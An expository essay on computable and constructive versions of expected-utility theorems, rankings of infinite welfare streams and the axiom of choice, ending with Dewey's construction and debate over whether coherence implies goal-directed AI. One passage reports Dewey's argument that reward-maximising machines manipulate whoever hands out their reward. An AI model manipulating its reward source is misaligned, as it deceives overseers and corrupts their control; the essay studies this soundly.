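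For Prasad, she is *unable to compare* the two options at 20 degrees, whereas a classical theorist would call her indifferent. She is indifferent only if she can rule out ever preferring one of them after learning more. She can't rule this out at 20 degrees, because any reading is compatible with both 19.99 and 20.01, so she has neither a preference nor indifference. She also can never assert that the options are incomparable, since a better reading might prove her wrong.

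Other limits on an agent can have a similar effect. Prasad describes work by Mamoru Kaneko (2020), whose agents can only think about probabilities with a limited number of decimal places. For instance, if Maria could handle only tenths, she might prefer an option to a 0.6 chance of the concert and prefer a 0.7 chance to the option, but she couldn't compare the option with any chance in between. Kaneko represents such preferences with two numbers instead of one, and recovers ordinary expected utility as the number of decimal places allowed goes to infinity.

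### An agent with three stages and no utility function

Prasad proves with a three-stage example that the classical theorem fails in this setting. At stage 0 a mathematical conjecture is unresolved. In one possible future, stage 1, somebody has proved it, and in the other, stage 2, somebody has refuted it. To make the example concrete, suppose certificate *T* pays £100 if the conjecture is true, and certificate *F* pays £100 if it is false. The agent prefers *T* at stage 1 and *F* at stage 2, and she can't compare them at stage 0. When she knows which certificate is better, she ranks lotteries over the two by the chance of getting it.

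1. At stage 1 she is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, so she obeys the axioms. The same is true at stage 2, with the ranking reversed.

2. At stage 0 she has no strict preferences. Each of Prasad's axioms takes the form "if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, then …", and so she obeys them trivially.

3. Suppose that a utility function represents her at all three stages. At stage 0 she could then work out *u*(*T*) and *u*(*F*) to any precision, and whatever she confirms at stage 0 remains true afterwards. Each certificate must therefore have the same utility at every stage. (In the formal version, utilities vary continuously over the stages, and every continuous function on these three stages is constant.)

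4. At stage 1, *u*(*T*) must be greater than *u*(*F*). At stage 2 it must be smaller. No pair of fixed numbers does both, so she has no utility function.

The classical proof avoids this difficulty by first splitting into two cases. Either the agent strictly prefers some lottery to another or she is indifferent between all of them, and the law of excluded middle guarantees that one of these holds. At stage 0 of the example, the agent can't assert either case. She has no strict preference yet, and she can't claim indifference because she knows that a proof or a refutation would give her a preference.

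A follower of Savage would reply that she should treat the certificates as bets and buy the one more likely to pay. Prasad asks whether stages of knowledge can serve as Savage's states, but leaves the question to a separate paper. One difficulty is that if the conjecture is true, a refutation was never possible, so one of the two "states" is a contradiction that nobody has noticed yet. The example shows that the axioms, in their constructive form, do not give a utility function to somebody who finds the certificates incomparable, but it doesn't show that people *should* find them incomparable.

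### The condition that restores the theorem

To recover the theorem, Prasad adds a condition called minimal comparability. At every stage, the agent must be able to assert either that she is indifferent between all lotteries or that she strictly prefers some lottery to another. She needs only one such pair and may be unable to compare the rest. In classical logic, the condition is always true.

Once we have a ranked pair, we can calibrate other lotteries against it as in the classical proof. Prasad constructs each balancing probability from two sets of fractions, those whose mixtures are worse than the given lottery and those whose mixtures are better. Prasad also replaces the usual ordering axiom with one suited to incomplete knowledge, so that the two sets close in on a single number. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers *Q* to *P*, then any third lottery is either better than *P* or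 worse than *Q*. If we take the 1/3 and 2/3 mixtures as *P* and *Q*, the axiom guarantees that one of the two side-by-side programs will finish.

Adding a ranked pair does not give the certificates a utility at stage 0. Suppose the agent always prefers £20 to £10, and that certificate *T* is as good to her as £20 once somebody has proved the conjecture and as good as £10 once somebody has refuted it. The stakes can be as small as we like. At stage 0, she would have to find *T* either better than a lottery with a 1/3 chance of £20 and otherwise £10, or worse than the same lottery with a 2/3 chance of £20. A refutation would overturn the first answer and a proof would overturn the second, so neither program finishes at stage 0 and the agent now violates the ordering axiom. Prasad handles such cases by restricting the lotteries over which the agent has preferences at each stage. The certificates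 then have utilities at stages 1 and 2, but not at stage 0.

The picnic is easier to deal with, because Maria has a utility function with no jump. If we measure the temperature *x* in units of 20 degrees, so that her ranking flips at *x* = 1, this function gives the museum utility 1 at every temperature and the picnic utility *x*. The usual calibration instead gives the better outing utility 1 and the worse one 0, so both values jump at the threshold, where Maria can't determine with any thermometer which side she is on.

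Maria's preferences can also be represented by a second utility function, which gives the picnic 0 and the museum (1 − *x*)² below the threshold and −(1 − *x*)² above it. To turn it into the first function, which gives the museum 1 − *x*, we have to divide by the distance between *x* and 1. This means multiplying by 10 at 22 degrees and by 100 at 20.2 degrees, and at the threshold we would have to divide by zero. In the classical theorem, any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a change of scale, but that isn't true here. If Maria also prefers £20 to £10 in all weathers, we can use the two sums to fix the scale, and the classical result holds again.

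The picnic also shows that minimal comparability is not necessary for a utility function, because without the money Maria violates it at the threshold and still has a utility function. The condition is also local, so different temperature ranges may use different ranked pairs, and scales based on different pairs might not fit together. Prasad needs a stronger condition, in which the pairs fit together across all the ranges, to get a single utility function that covers them all.

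Prasad's other solution is to assume the law of excluded middle for every statement about the agent's preferences. The three main axioms are then equivalent to the existence of a utility function, as in the classical theorem, and no options are incomparable. But the theory can no longer describe somebody who has not yet found out whether a statement is true.

### A program that produces the utilities

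In a 2025 paper in *Synthese*, Lopez-Wild uses ordinary classical logic and instead asks what a program can compute from an agent's complete ranking of all lotteries.

Lopez-Wild allows infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, because economists usually do. A program cannot take an arbitrary real number as input, since the number may have infinitely many digits. He therefore starts with simple outcomes that can be listed and that approximate all the others as closely as we like, as fractions approximate the real numbers. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a fraction as its probability, so a finite code can describe it completely.

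He calls a preference relation *computable continuous* if it meets two conditions. First, a strict preference must survive sufficiently small changes in the gambles. Second, there must be two programs that take any simple gamble, one listing everything the agent strictly prefers to it and the other everything she likes strictly less. There are too many gambles to list individually, so the programs list regions, each containing all the gambles within some distance of a simple one. If the agent prefers *Q* to *P*, one of the lists will eventually confirm it, but neither list ever confirms a tie.

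His main results are three theorems and a corollary.

1. Theorem 1 concerns an agent whose preferences are computable continuous and obey the independence and continuity axioms. There is a computable function on lotteries that ranks them as she does and gives every mixture the average of its parts.

2. Theorem 2 takes the utility of an outcome to be the value of the lottery that yields it for certain. The resulting utility function is computable, and the agent ranks lotteries by its expected value. A corollary adds that any two computable utility functions for her differ by a computable change of scale.

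3. Theorem 3 goes in the other direction, but only partly. If a utility function is computable and the space of outcomes is *computably compact*, then maximising its expectation produces computable continuous preferences that obey the axioms. Computable compactness means that whenever an endless list of regions covers the whole space, a program can find a finite part of the list that already does. The numbers from 0 to 1 have this property, and the whole number line does not.

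The proof of Theorem 1 measures utility by comparing gambles with mixtures. Lopez-Wild fixes two simple gambles *R* and *S*, with *S* strictly better, and gives them utilities 0 and 1. For any fraction *q* between 0 and 1, the mixture of *R* and *S* with a chance *q* of *S* has utility *q* and is itself a simple gamble. A program can confirm that a gamble *D* has utility below *q* by waiting for *D* to turn up among the gambles worse than that mixture. For gambles outside the range from *R* to *S*, it uses the same comparisons as the classical proof. By running the tests for many fractions together, the program can narrow the utility of *D* to as small an interval as we like.

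Both lists are necessary, as an agent with only one of them shows. Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *h* be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every program *n* that eventually halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose the agent gives home utility 0, the concert utility 1 and the film utility *h*, and ranks lotteries by expected utility. Her preferences obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

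We can list the mixtures of home and the concert that are worse than the film by running all the programs side by side and adding 1/2ⁿ to a running total whenever program *n* halts. Any mixture whose chance of the concert is below the total is worse than the film. But no program can list the mixtures that are better, because with both lists we could calculate *h* to any precision. Once the total came within 1/2ⁿ of *h*, we would know that any of the first *n* programs that hadn't yet halted never would, since halting would add at least 1/2ⁿ and push the total past *h*. We could then solve Turing's problem, which no program can do.

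So the classical theorem gives this agent a utility function that no program can compute. Her number *h* is only limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the answer, but without any signal that they have settled. Lopez-Wild thinks it reasonable to assume that people, animals and existing algorithms are computable agents. If they are, none of them has her preferences.

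Theorem 3 requires compactness. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether this requirement can be dropped, but it can't be dropped entirely. Suppose a gambler ranks gambles by average winnings. A one-in-a-million chance of £1 million is worth £1 to her, as is a one-in-a-billion chance of £1 billion, so she prefers either to a certain 50p. As the odds lengthen and the prize grows to match, the gambles come arbitrarily close to a certainty of nothing, which she likes less than 50p. An arbitrarily small change in a gamble can therefore reverse her preference, so her preference is not computable continuous, even though her utility function is just the amount won and is easy to compute.

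The same trick works against any utility function without an upper limit. But the proof of Theorem 3 uses compactness only to bound the utilities, so assuming bounded utilities should be enough. The need for bounded utilities also limits the scope of the first two theorems. Lopez-Wild correctly says that they cover agents with preferences over all probability distributions on the real numbers, but an investor who cares only about average profit is not such an agent.

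### Whether the two theorems need the same assumption

Lopez-Wild's proof starts from a strictly ranked pair, and Prasad's minimal comparability provides one unless the agent is indifferent between everything. Prasad's paper and Lopez-Wild's preprint do not mention each other, but both use the pair to set the zero and the unit of the utility scale, and neither can calibrate utilities without it.

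The two results rest on different assumptions. Lopez-Wild deals separately with an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries. A constant function represents her preferences. By the excluded middle, every agent either is indifferent between all lotteries or isn't, and a computable utility function exists in either case. Prasad, by contrast, requires that the agent be able to *assert* which case she is in.

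The difference matters when we study an unfamiliar agent. If the agent has a strict preference, we can find one by checking all pairs of simple gambles in parallel until a list confirms it, but if she has none, the search never ends and we can never be sure that she has none. To follow Lopez-Wild's proof as a set of instructions, we therefore need to know that the agent has at least one strict preference, which we may not be able to learn from the lists. For most agents this is a harmless assumption. Prasad's certificates are an exception, because at stage 0 the agent can't say whether she has a strict preference.

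### Probabilities as well as utilities

Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities, and Lopez-Wild asks whether a program could compute both from an agent's preferences. His *Computable Qualitative Probability* does part of this by showing how to compute a probability for each event from judgements that one event is more likely than another.

Earlier, we measured Maria's probability for rain by comparing it with sequences of coin tosses. Lopez-Wild's program constructs the equivalent of coin tosses from events that the agent already compares. It divides all possibilities into two equally likely halves, divides each half again in the same way, and continues. After ten rounds there are 1,024 equally likely pieces, and the program compares rain with the first piece, the first two pieces, the first three, and so on. At most one of these comparisons is a tie, so the program can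 run them all at once, as the side-by-side test did with two questions, and stop when no more than one is unfinished. The finished comparisons give the probability to within about a thousandth.

Finding equal halves is harder, because no list confirms that two events are equally likely. Lopez-Wild builds the halves gradually, and each step leaves a remainder at most half as likely as the one before. At one point the preprint says that a program can determine whether two events are exactly tied, but its own definition does not guarantee this. A more careful proof may well establish the same result, because a program could work with halves that are only nearly equal.

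Lopez-Wild leaves the natural next step, a computable version of Savage's theorem, to future work. A later result suggests that such a version could not cover all of Savage's agents. Savage allows probabilities that are only *finitely additive*. For example, someone who expects a random whole number to come up may give each particular number probability zero, even though some number is certain to come up. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) proves that such probabilities are not computable. The result applies to spaces of events built from a listable collection, which include most of those that statisticians use.

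Lopez-Wild concludes from this that rationality cannot require people to do what no computable agent can do, since people are computable agents. The philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended the opposite view, that norms describe a perfect reasoner and need not be attainable. She objects that if we excuse some human limitations, such as a small memory, but not others, such as a tendency to reason badly about statistics, the line between them is only a convention. David Thorstad replies that we can draw the line at fixed features of an agent's mind. Lopez-Wild prefers to draw it at what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory, since that limit is the same for everyone.

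### Where computation fails

A utility function may be harder to compute from a ranking of sure outcomes alone, because there are no lotteries to measure the outcomes against. Debreu proved that a continuous ranking of a continuum of options has a utility function, but in 1991 Douglas Bridges and Fred Richman published a counterexample to the version of his theorem in which everything has to be computable. In *Computable preference and utility* (2000), Richter and Wong developed a theory of preferences and utility functions within computability theory.

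Even an agent with computable utilities may be unable to make the best choice from a menu. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film, and a program lists her options. It lists the film immediately, and lists the concert if and only if some other program halts. An agent who could always pick the best option from such menus could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. Alain Lewis proved more generally in 1985 that no program can carry out a non-trivial rational choice function over a broad class of menus, even when each menu has a computable description.

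The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* makes a similar argument against rational agents in general. Suppose an agent is asked whether a program halts and is paid more for the correct answer. If rational agents always choose the option that is best for them, a rational agent must always answer correctly, which no computable agent can do. The argument works if "best" means the option that actually turns out best. But an agent who maximises expected utility chooses according to probabilities. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the program halts, she should answer yes, whether or not it does. The post therefore refutes a very demanding idea of rationality, but not the one that von Neumann and Morgenstern axiomatised.

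A computable choice may also take too long to compute. Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) studies decisions with many parts and requires that the time needed not grow too quickly with the number of parts. Suppose a household must decide whether to buy each of fifty items. If each item has its own value and total utility is the sum of these values, fifty separate comparisons are enough. But if a printer is worthless without paper, and paper without a desk, the household may have to consider combinations of items, of which there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

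A clever method can sometimes avoid checking every option. But Camara proved, assuming a standard conjecture about which problems are hard for computers, that no fast method exists for most ways the parts of a decision can interact. If someone's choices obey the expected utility axioms and can be computed quickly, they look like the choices of a person who divides a large decision into smaller ones and makes each separately. Economists call this "choice bracketing" and often treat it as a mistake. In the simplest case, where every part of the decision matters in the same way, the utility function must be a sum of terms, one for each part.

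Camara also considered someone whose real goals do involve such interactions. She can't maximise her own utility function in a reasonable time. She could obey the axioms by maximising a simpler function, but she can sometimes achieve her real goals better with a rule of thumb that violates the axioms.

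## Rankings of infinite futures that no one can write down

No program can compute the number *h*, but one sentence is enough to define it. Economists who study how to weigh the interests of different generations can prove that a certain kind of ranking of possible futures exists, but on the usual axioms of mathematics nobody can even define such a ranking and prove that the definition works.

A future here is an infinite sequence of numbers, such as (3, 5, 4, …), that give the welfare of the first generation, the second, the third and so on. The ranking must satisfy two rules.

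- Pareto: a change that raises at least one generation's level and lowers none is an improvement.
- Anonymity: swapping the levels of finitely many generations makes no difference.

Anonymity rules out discounting, or giving later generations less weight, which Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The rule has to be limited to finitely many swaps. Raising generation 2 in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) from 0 to 1 leaves infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we could get the same future by rearranging infinitely many generations. If such rearrangements made no difference, the new future would rank no higher than the old one, even though generation 2 is better off and no one is worse off.

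### Pairs that the rules leave unranked

Together, the two rules let us compare some futures in which one generation gains and another loses. For example, (4, 7, 1, 1, …) is better than (6, 4, 1, 1, …), because swapping its first two levels gives (7, 4, 1, 1, …), which is higher for generation 1 and equal for everyone else.

The rules do not rank Odd, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), against Even, (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which are named after the generations that do well. Finitely many swaps change only the beginning of a sequence. After that, each future still has a 1 wherever the other has a 0, so neither can be at least as high everywhere. The rules also do not rank (3, 3, 0, 0, …), which is more equal, against (7, 0, 0, 0, …), which has the higher total.

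The rules leave most pairs of futures unranked. Suppose we pick every level in two futures independently at random between 0 and 1. The chance that one particular future is higher in each of the first *n* generations is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Reordering doesn't help, because the finite reorderings can be listed one by one and each adds a probability of zero. The rules therefore rank a random pair with probability zero, as Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*

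### Filling the gaps with the axiom of choice

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that a complete ranking obeying both rules still exists. His proof uses a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 to extend the partial ranking to a complete one. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, give an easy-to-follow version of the proof.

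1. Treat futures that differ only by finitely many swaps as a single item. Any ranking of the items then obeys anonymity.
2. Rank item *A* above item *B* if some future in *A* is at least as high everywhere as some future in *B*. This is all that the two rules settle.
3. Take an unranked pair, declare one item better, and add whatever follows by transitivity. A contradiction could arise only if the other item already ranked higher, and the pair was unranked.
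4. Continue until no unranked pair is left. No step reverses an earlier comparison, so the result obeys Pareto.

This would be a method of construction, like Dean's for utility functions, if the items fitted into a numbered list. They don't, so even after steps 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, some pairs would still be unranked. To reach every pair, we need an order that continues beyond any numbered list and always has a definite next pair.

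The axiom of choice guarantees such an order. Under this axiom of set theory, we can pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even when nobody can state a rule for picking. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. We can select one shoe from each pair by taking the left one. There is no such rule for identical socks, but the axiom implies that a selection still exists.

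We may declare either Odd or Even better in step 3, and either choice leads to a complete ranking that obeys the rules, so the proof doesn't determine which is better.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another method, which looks less arbitrary. We add up each future's welfare to date, and call one future at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a "large" set of dates. The large sets are those that belong to a chosen free ultrafilter. For any set of dates, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. No finite set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is always large. Odd is ahead of Even at every odd date and level with it at every even date, so Odd is better if the odd dates form a large set, and the two are equally good if the even dates do. Ultrafilters of both kinds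 exist, again by the axiom of choice.

### A complete ranking without a utility function

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no such ranking is continuous. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function from futures to real numbers represents such a ranking. Their result holds even if every generation's level is 0 or 1, and the proof resembles the one for the dictionary ranking.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put into a numbered list. For any real number *r* between 0 and 1, let *x*(*r*) be the future in which generation *n* has level 1 if the *n*th fraction is below *r*, and level 0 otherwise. Let *y*(*r*) be the same future with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, *y*(*r*) is better than *x*(*r*), so a utility function would give *y*(*r*) a higher value, leaving an interval between the two values.

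Now take a larger number *s*. There are infinitely many fractions between *r* and *s*, so *x*(*s*) has infinitely many 1s where *x*(*r*) has 0s. We can swap the extra 1 in *y*(*r*) into one of those places if necessary, and *x*(*s*) is still higher in the others. So *x*(*s*) is better than *y*(*r*), and the interval for *s* lies entirely above the interval for *r*. As we saw with the dictionary ranking, there can't be a separate interval for every real number.

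### Why nobody can exhibit one

Suppose we toss a coin for each generation in each of two futures, *X* and *Y*, with heads for level 1 and tails for level 0. Mathematicians call a set of results measurable if it has a definite probability. Zame proved that the set of pairs in which *X* is at least as good as *Y* is not measurable, whichever complete ranking we use. To see why, suppose the set were measurable.

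1. By symmetry, "*X* is better" and "*Y* is better" have the same probability.
2. Hold *Y* fixed. Whether a random *X* is better than *Y* doesn't depend on the order of any finite number of tosses. By a standard result, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, such an event has probability 0 or 1. Applying the law again to *Y*, we find that "*X* is better" has probability 0 or 1 overall.
3. "*X* is better" and "*Y* is better" can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. Almost all pairs tie, and there is some future *Z* that ties with almost every future.
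4. Reverse the first toss in every future. The results are as random as before, so almost all the altered futures also tie with *Z*. Some future and its altered version therefore both tie with *Z*, and so with each other. But they differ only in generation 1, and by Pareto one of them is better.

Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by colouring every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue. For an ordinary colouring, some infinite set has infinite subsets that are all the same colour. A colouring with no such set is non-Ramsey. Lauwers cuts the timeline into blocks at the numbers in a set *S*. He gives level 1 to alternate blocks in one future and to the remaining blocks in another, then colours *S* by which future is better. Removing numbers from *S* merges blocks, and he shows that some removal always changes the colour, so the colouring is non-Ramsey. His argument needs only a weaker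 Pareto rule, which applies only when infinitely many generations gain.

We can use sets like these to work out how much of the axiom of choice the ranking requires. Almost all of economics and classical analysis needs only the axiom of dependent choice, which allows an infinite series of choices, each depending on the one before. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable. Svensson's ranking doesn't exist in that model, so nobody can prove from the basic axioms and dependent choice alone that it exists.

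Solovay built a second model, in which the full axiom of choice holds and every *definable* set of real numbers is measurable. Zame concludes that nobody can define a ranking and prove from the standard axioms, including choice, that it obeys both rules.

This is slightly weaker than saying that no ranking is definable. Kurt Gödel described a universe of sets built up in stages by stated operations, and Fatalini and Serafin (2026) point out in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* that the axiom of choice is true there. A single formula orders all the sets in that universe. We could use it to decide which unranked pair comes next, and the resulting ranking would have a definition. But the standard axioms don't settle whether all sets belong to Gödel's universe, and many set theorists think that some don't. Even if they all do, we couldn't use the definition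 to calculate the ranking. If a program could work out the ranking, even by guesses that eventually settle, the ranking would be measurable, and Zame's theorem rules that out.

Zame also argued, incorrectly, that almost all pairs must tie under any such ranking, in a sense of "almost all" that applies to non-measurable sets. In Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, two futures tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other, which has probability zero. Zame's later theorems still hold, because he uses the claim only where the sets are measurable. The forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* repeats the false claim. It also describes the existence of the ranking as independent of the axioms *with* choice, but Svensson proved it from those axioms.

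### Whether existence is enough

One view is that the ranking exists even though no one can write it down. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2007) do not require a utility function and study which additional fairness conditions a complete ranking can meet. If a ranking exists, someone who accepts Pareto and anonymity and wants to compare every pair of futures is not contradicting herself.

Others reply that a ranking nobody can state or apply can't guide a choice. The economist Susumu Cato wrote of a similar object that it "exists, but it is invisible to us". The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared a non-constructive existence proof to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is. Lauwers repeats the comparison and adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure.

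I think the second view is right about guidance. No computer could work out such a ranking, so it isn't like perfect play in chess, which nobody knows but a large enough computer could work out. There is also more than one such ranking. Odd is better than Even in some and worse in others, and the two rules give no reason to choose between them. We are merely ignorant of the answer only if one ranking is correct, and the existence proof doesn't show that one is.

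Permutation invariance also gives a positive reason to leave Odd and Even unranked. This condition says that relabelling the generations in the same way in both futures never changes which is better. Exchanging each odd generation with the next even one turns Odd into Even and Even into Odd, so a complete ranking that satisfies the condition must make them tie. If we then raise generation 2 in Odd from 0 to 1, a similar relabelling that leaves generation 2 alone exchanges the improved Odd with Even, so these must tie as well. Odd would then tie with its own improvement, which violates Pareto. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, keep both conditions and allow some pairs of futures to go unranked. They characterise one utilitarian ranking as the largest that satisfies Pareto, permutation invariance and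 one further axiom.

A more general objection is to using the axiom of choice in economics at all. Tadeusz Litak, in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy* (2018), argues that a result about infinitely many people is legitimate only if it tells us something about finite populations, and that results resting on unrestricted choice fail this test. Fatalini and Serafin prefer to ask how much choice each object needs. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, had shown that the ranking needs more choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do. Fatalini and Serafin prove that it needs less than a free ultrafilter does, though this doesn't make the ranking any easier to use.

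### What a planner can do instead

A planner can accept an incomplete ranking. Under the overtaking rule, one future is better than another if its lead in total welfare to date eventually stays above some positive amount. This rule satisfies Pareto and anonymity, and it ranks (7, 0, 0, …) above (3, 3, 0, …). It doesn't rank Odd and Even, because Odd's lead keeps returning to zero.

Zame also lists a "patient limit" rule, which ranks one sequence above another if its discounted value is higher at every discount rate close enough to zero. It ranks Odd above Even. But it also ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), so it violates anonymity, although Zame presents it as treating generations equally.

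A planner can also weaken one of the two rules. A planner who gives up anonymity can discount later generations, and then has a utility function that is easy to calculate. If each generation counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, people a hundred generations from now count for about 1/38,000 as much as people today.

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, still find no utility function and no explicit description under one slightly weaker version of Pareto. Lauwers points out that if Pareto applies only when *every* generation is better off, and levels are whole numbers from 0 upwards, we can rank futures by their lowest level. This ranking is explicit and has a utility function, but it ranks (0, 9, 9, 9, …) no higher than (0, 0, 0, 0, …).

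Finally, a planner can restrict which futures to consider. If welfare always settles at some constant level, the overtaking rule ranks every pair. The future with the higher final level is better, and if the final levels are equal, we add up the finitely many differences. More generally, if the futures can be put in a numbered list and we can tell which pairs the two rules already rank, we can rank the remaining pairs one at a time without the axiom of choice, though the result may depend on the order of the list.

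Restrictions can also come from economics. Piacquadio's *Intergenerational Fairness* cites work by Geir Asheim and others that assumes investment is productive. Suppose the first two generations would have levels 6 and 4, and that generation 2 gains 3 units if generation 1 gives up 2. The two rules already rank the result, 4 and 7, as better, so the planner should invest even if she can't say whether Odd is better than Even.

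## The claim that every computable agent maximises a utility function

If you already know how an agent behaves, you can write down a utility function for it that gives the value 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This works for any agent. Svensson's ranking of infinite futures also exists, but nobody can write it down.

This construction comes from a draft of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), a conference paper on how to give very intelligent machines their goals. The draft compares two designs. A reward maximiser tries to get as much reward as it can from an outside source, and Dewey argued that such machines characteristically manipulate whoever or whatever hands out the reward. An "O-maximizer" applies a utility function to the whole history of its own actions and observations. Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to find a characteristic behaviour for O-maximizers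 too, but that this was impossible because "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form". He introduced the construction to explain why he could not prove anything general about how utility maximisers behave. A later version of the paper leaves it out.

### Two junctions and a light

Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions. It always turns left at the first. A light then shows green or red, and the robot turns left on green and right on red. A history consists of the first turn, the colour of the light and the second turn, so there are eight possible histories. Dewey's function gives 1 to the two histories that the robot can produce and 0 to the other six.

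A machine that maximises the expected value of this function behaves exactly as the robot does, whatever probability it assigns to green. If it has turned left and sees green, another left turn leads to utility 1 and a right turn to 0, so it turns left. If it sees red, it turns right for the same reason. A left turn at the first junction therefore leads to utility 1 whatever the colour of the light, and a right turn leads to 0, so the machine turns left there.

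The argument has a small gap. If a gust of wind pushes the machine to the right at the first junction, every history still open to it has utility 0, so it can maximise utility without following the light. The robot would still follow the light. We can close the gap by giving one point of utility for each turn that matches the robot's rule.

| First turn | Light | Second turn | Dewey's function | One point per matching turn |
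|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Green | Left | 1 | 2 |
| Left | Green | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Red | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Red | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Green | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Green | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Red | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Red | Right | 0 | 1 |

A complete rule for the robot specifies the first turn, and then the second turn for each of the four combinations of first turn and light. That makes five choices between left and right, or 32 possible rules, and we could draw up a table like this for any of them. The same method works for any number of steps. If the agent is a computer program, its utility function is computable too, because another program can run the agent on each stage of a history and check whether its actions match those in the history.

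The method assumes that the agent never acts at random. If the robot tossed a coin at each junction, a utility maximiser could imitate it only by being indifferent between the two turns, but that indifference would not make it toss the coin.

### The Texas sharpshooter

In the LessWrong thread on whether to use only concepts "proved to exist", one participant cited Dewey's construction against people who denied that humans have utility functions. The participant argued that any computable agent has a utility function and that, as far as anyone can tell, the whole universe is computable. Navel-gazing, rushing around in circles and burning money all have corresponding utility functions.

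A critic called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. In the critic's view, the imitating machine runs a copy of the original agent to find out what the agent would do, labels that action with a 1 and performs it. It doesn't choose the action by comparing utilities, so the critic called the label a "uselessly spinning cog". The defender answered that without the labelling step the machine wouldn't be a utility maximiser, and the construction was meant to show that a utility maximiser can imitate any agent. The defender also thought that the original agent could be thrown away once the machine existed. The critic replied that this was impossible, because the machine contains a copy of it.

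Another example in the thread was an agent that chooses A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. No three numbers for A, B and C fit these choices, because A's number would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's. The defender replied that a utility function can also depend on what the agent has observed, since otherwise it couldn't represent someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich and would like jam next. A utility function can fit the circular choices if it treats "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes.

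The drawback, as an opponent had already pointed out, is that all of the agent's mistakes become part of its values. If a swindler talks Maria out of her savings, her utility function must give a high value to losing them to that swindler in exactly that way.

The defender is right that the function exists, and the critic was wrong that we could calculate it only in hindsight. If we have the robot's program, we can fill in the whole table before the robot reaches the first junction. But we must first work out how the robot will turn, so we learn nothing new about the robot from the table. By contrast, Maria's answer about the film let us predict her other choices, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. No observation of the robot could conflict with the claim that it maximises *some* function of its history.

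The defender's conclusion about humans therefore doesn't follow. Someone who says that people have no utility function usually means that no function of money, health or other familiar outcomes fits their choices. The Allais choices support this claim, and Dewey's construction doesn't weaken it. Another participant thought the main problem was moving from crowds to individuals, because economists can often treat a large crowd as if its members had utility functions, but it is a mistake to expect to find one in a particular member or in oneself.

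### Utilities over histories and over states

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used essentially the same construction to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a highly capable agent will make coherent choices, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue some goal, perhaps at our expense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response by another forum member, summarises Shah's objection in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For instance, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else.

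Shah's critics mostly accept this step. The response calls the argument technically sound but maintains that coherence and goals still have an important connection. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent might rate that history above all others.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a real agent already has particular preferences and beliefs, and that coherence combined with these restricts its behaviour. For example, a robot that values only a full battery and knows where the charger is can't coherently drive off in the other direction. That is true, but we can call driving away a mistake only because we assumed what the robot values, and the theorem doesn't supply that assumption.

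Shah calls the theorem "not very interesting" if outcomes are complete histories of the universe, because any behaviour is then consistent with it. Shah thinks it can be more interesting if outcomes are states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time.

The claim gains some content if rewards can depend only on states. For example, three rooms form a ring, and each minute an agent either stays where it is or moves to the next room. Its reward for each minute depends only on the room it is in. If the rooms are worth 0, 3 and 6, an agent that always moves gets an average of 3 a minute, whereas one that stays in the best room gets 6. In general, an agent that always moves earns the average of the three rewards, which equals the highest only if all three are the same. An agent that circles for ever therefore either values the rooms equally or is not maximising a reward of this kind.

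Even with this restriction, if the agent discounts later rewards by 10 per cent a minute, six of the eight possible rules for whether to stay or move in each room are each the single best rule for some set of rewards. The other two, always moving and always staying, are optimal only if all the rewards are equal. Always staying is optimal only if no room has a lower reward than the next one, and because the rooms form a ring, the rewards must then be equal.

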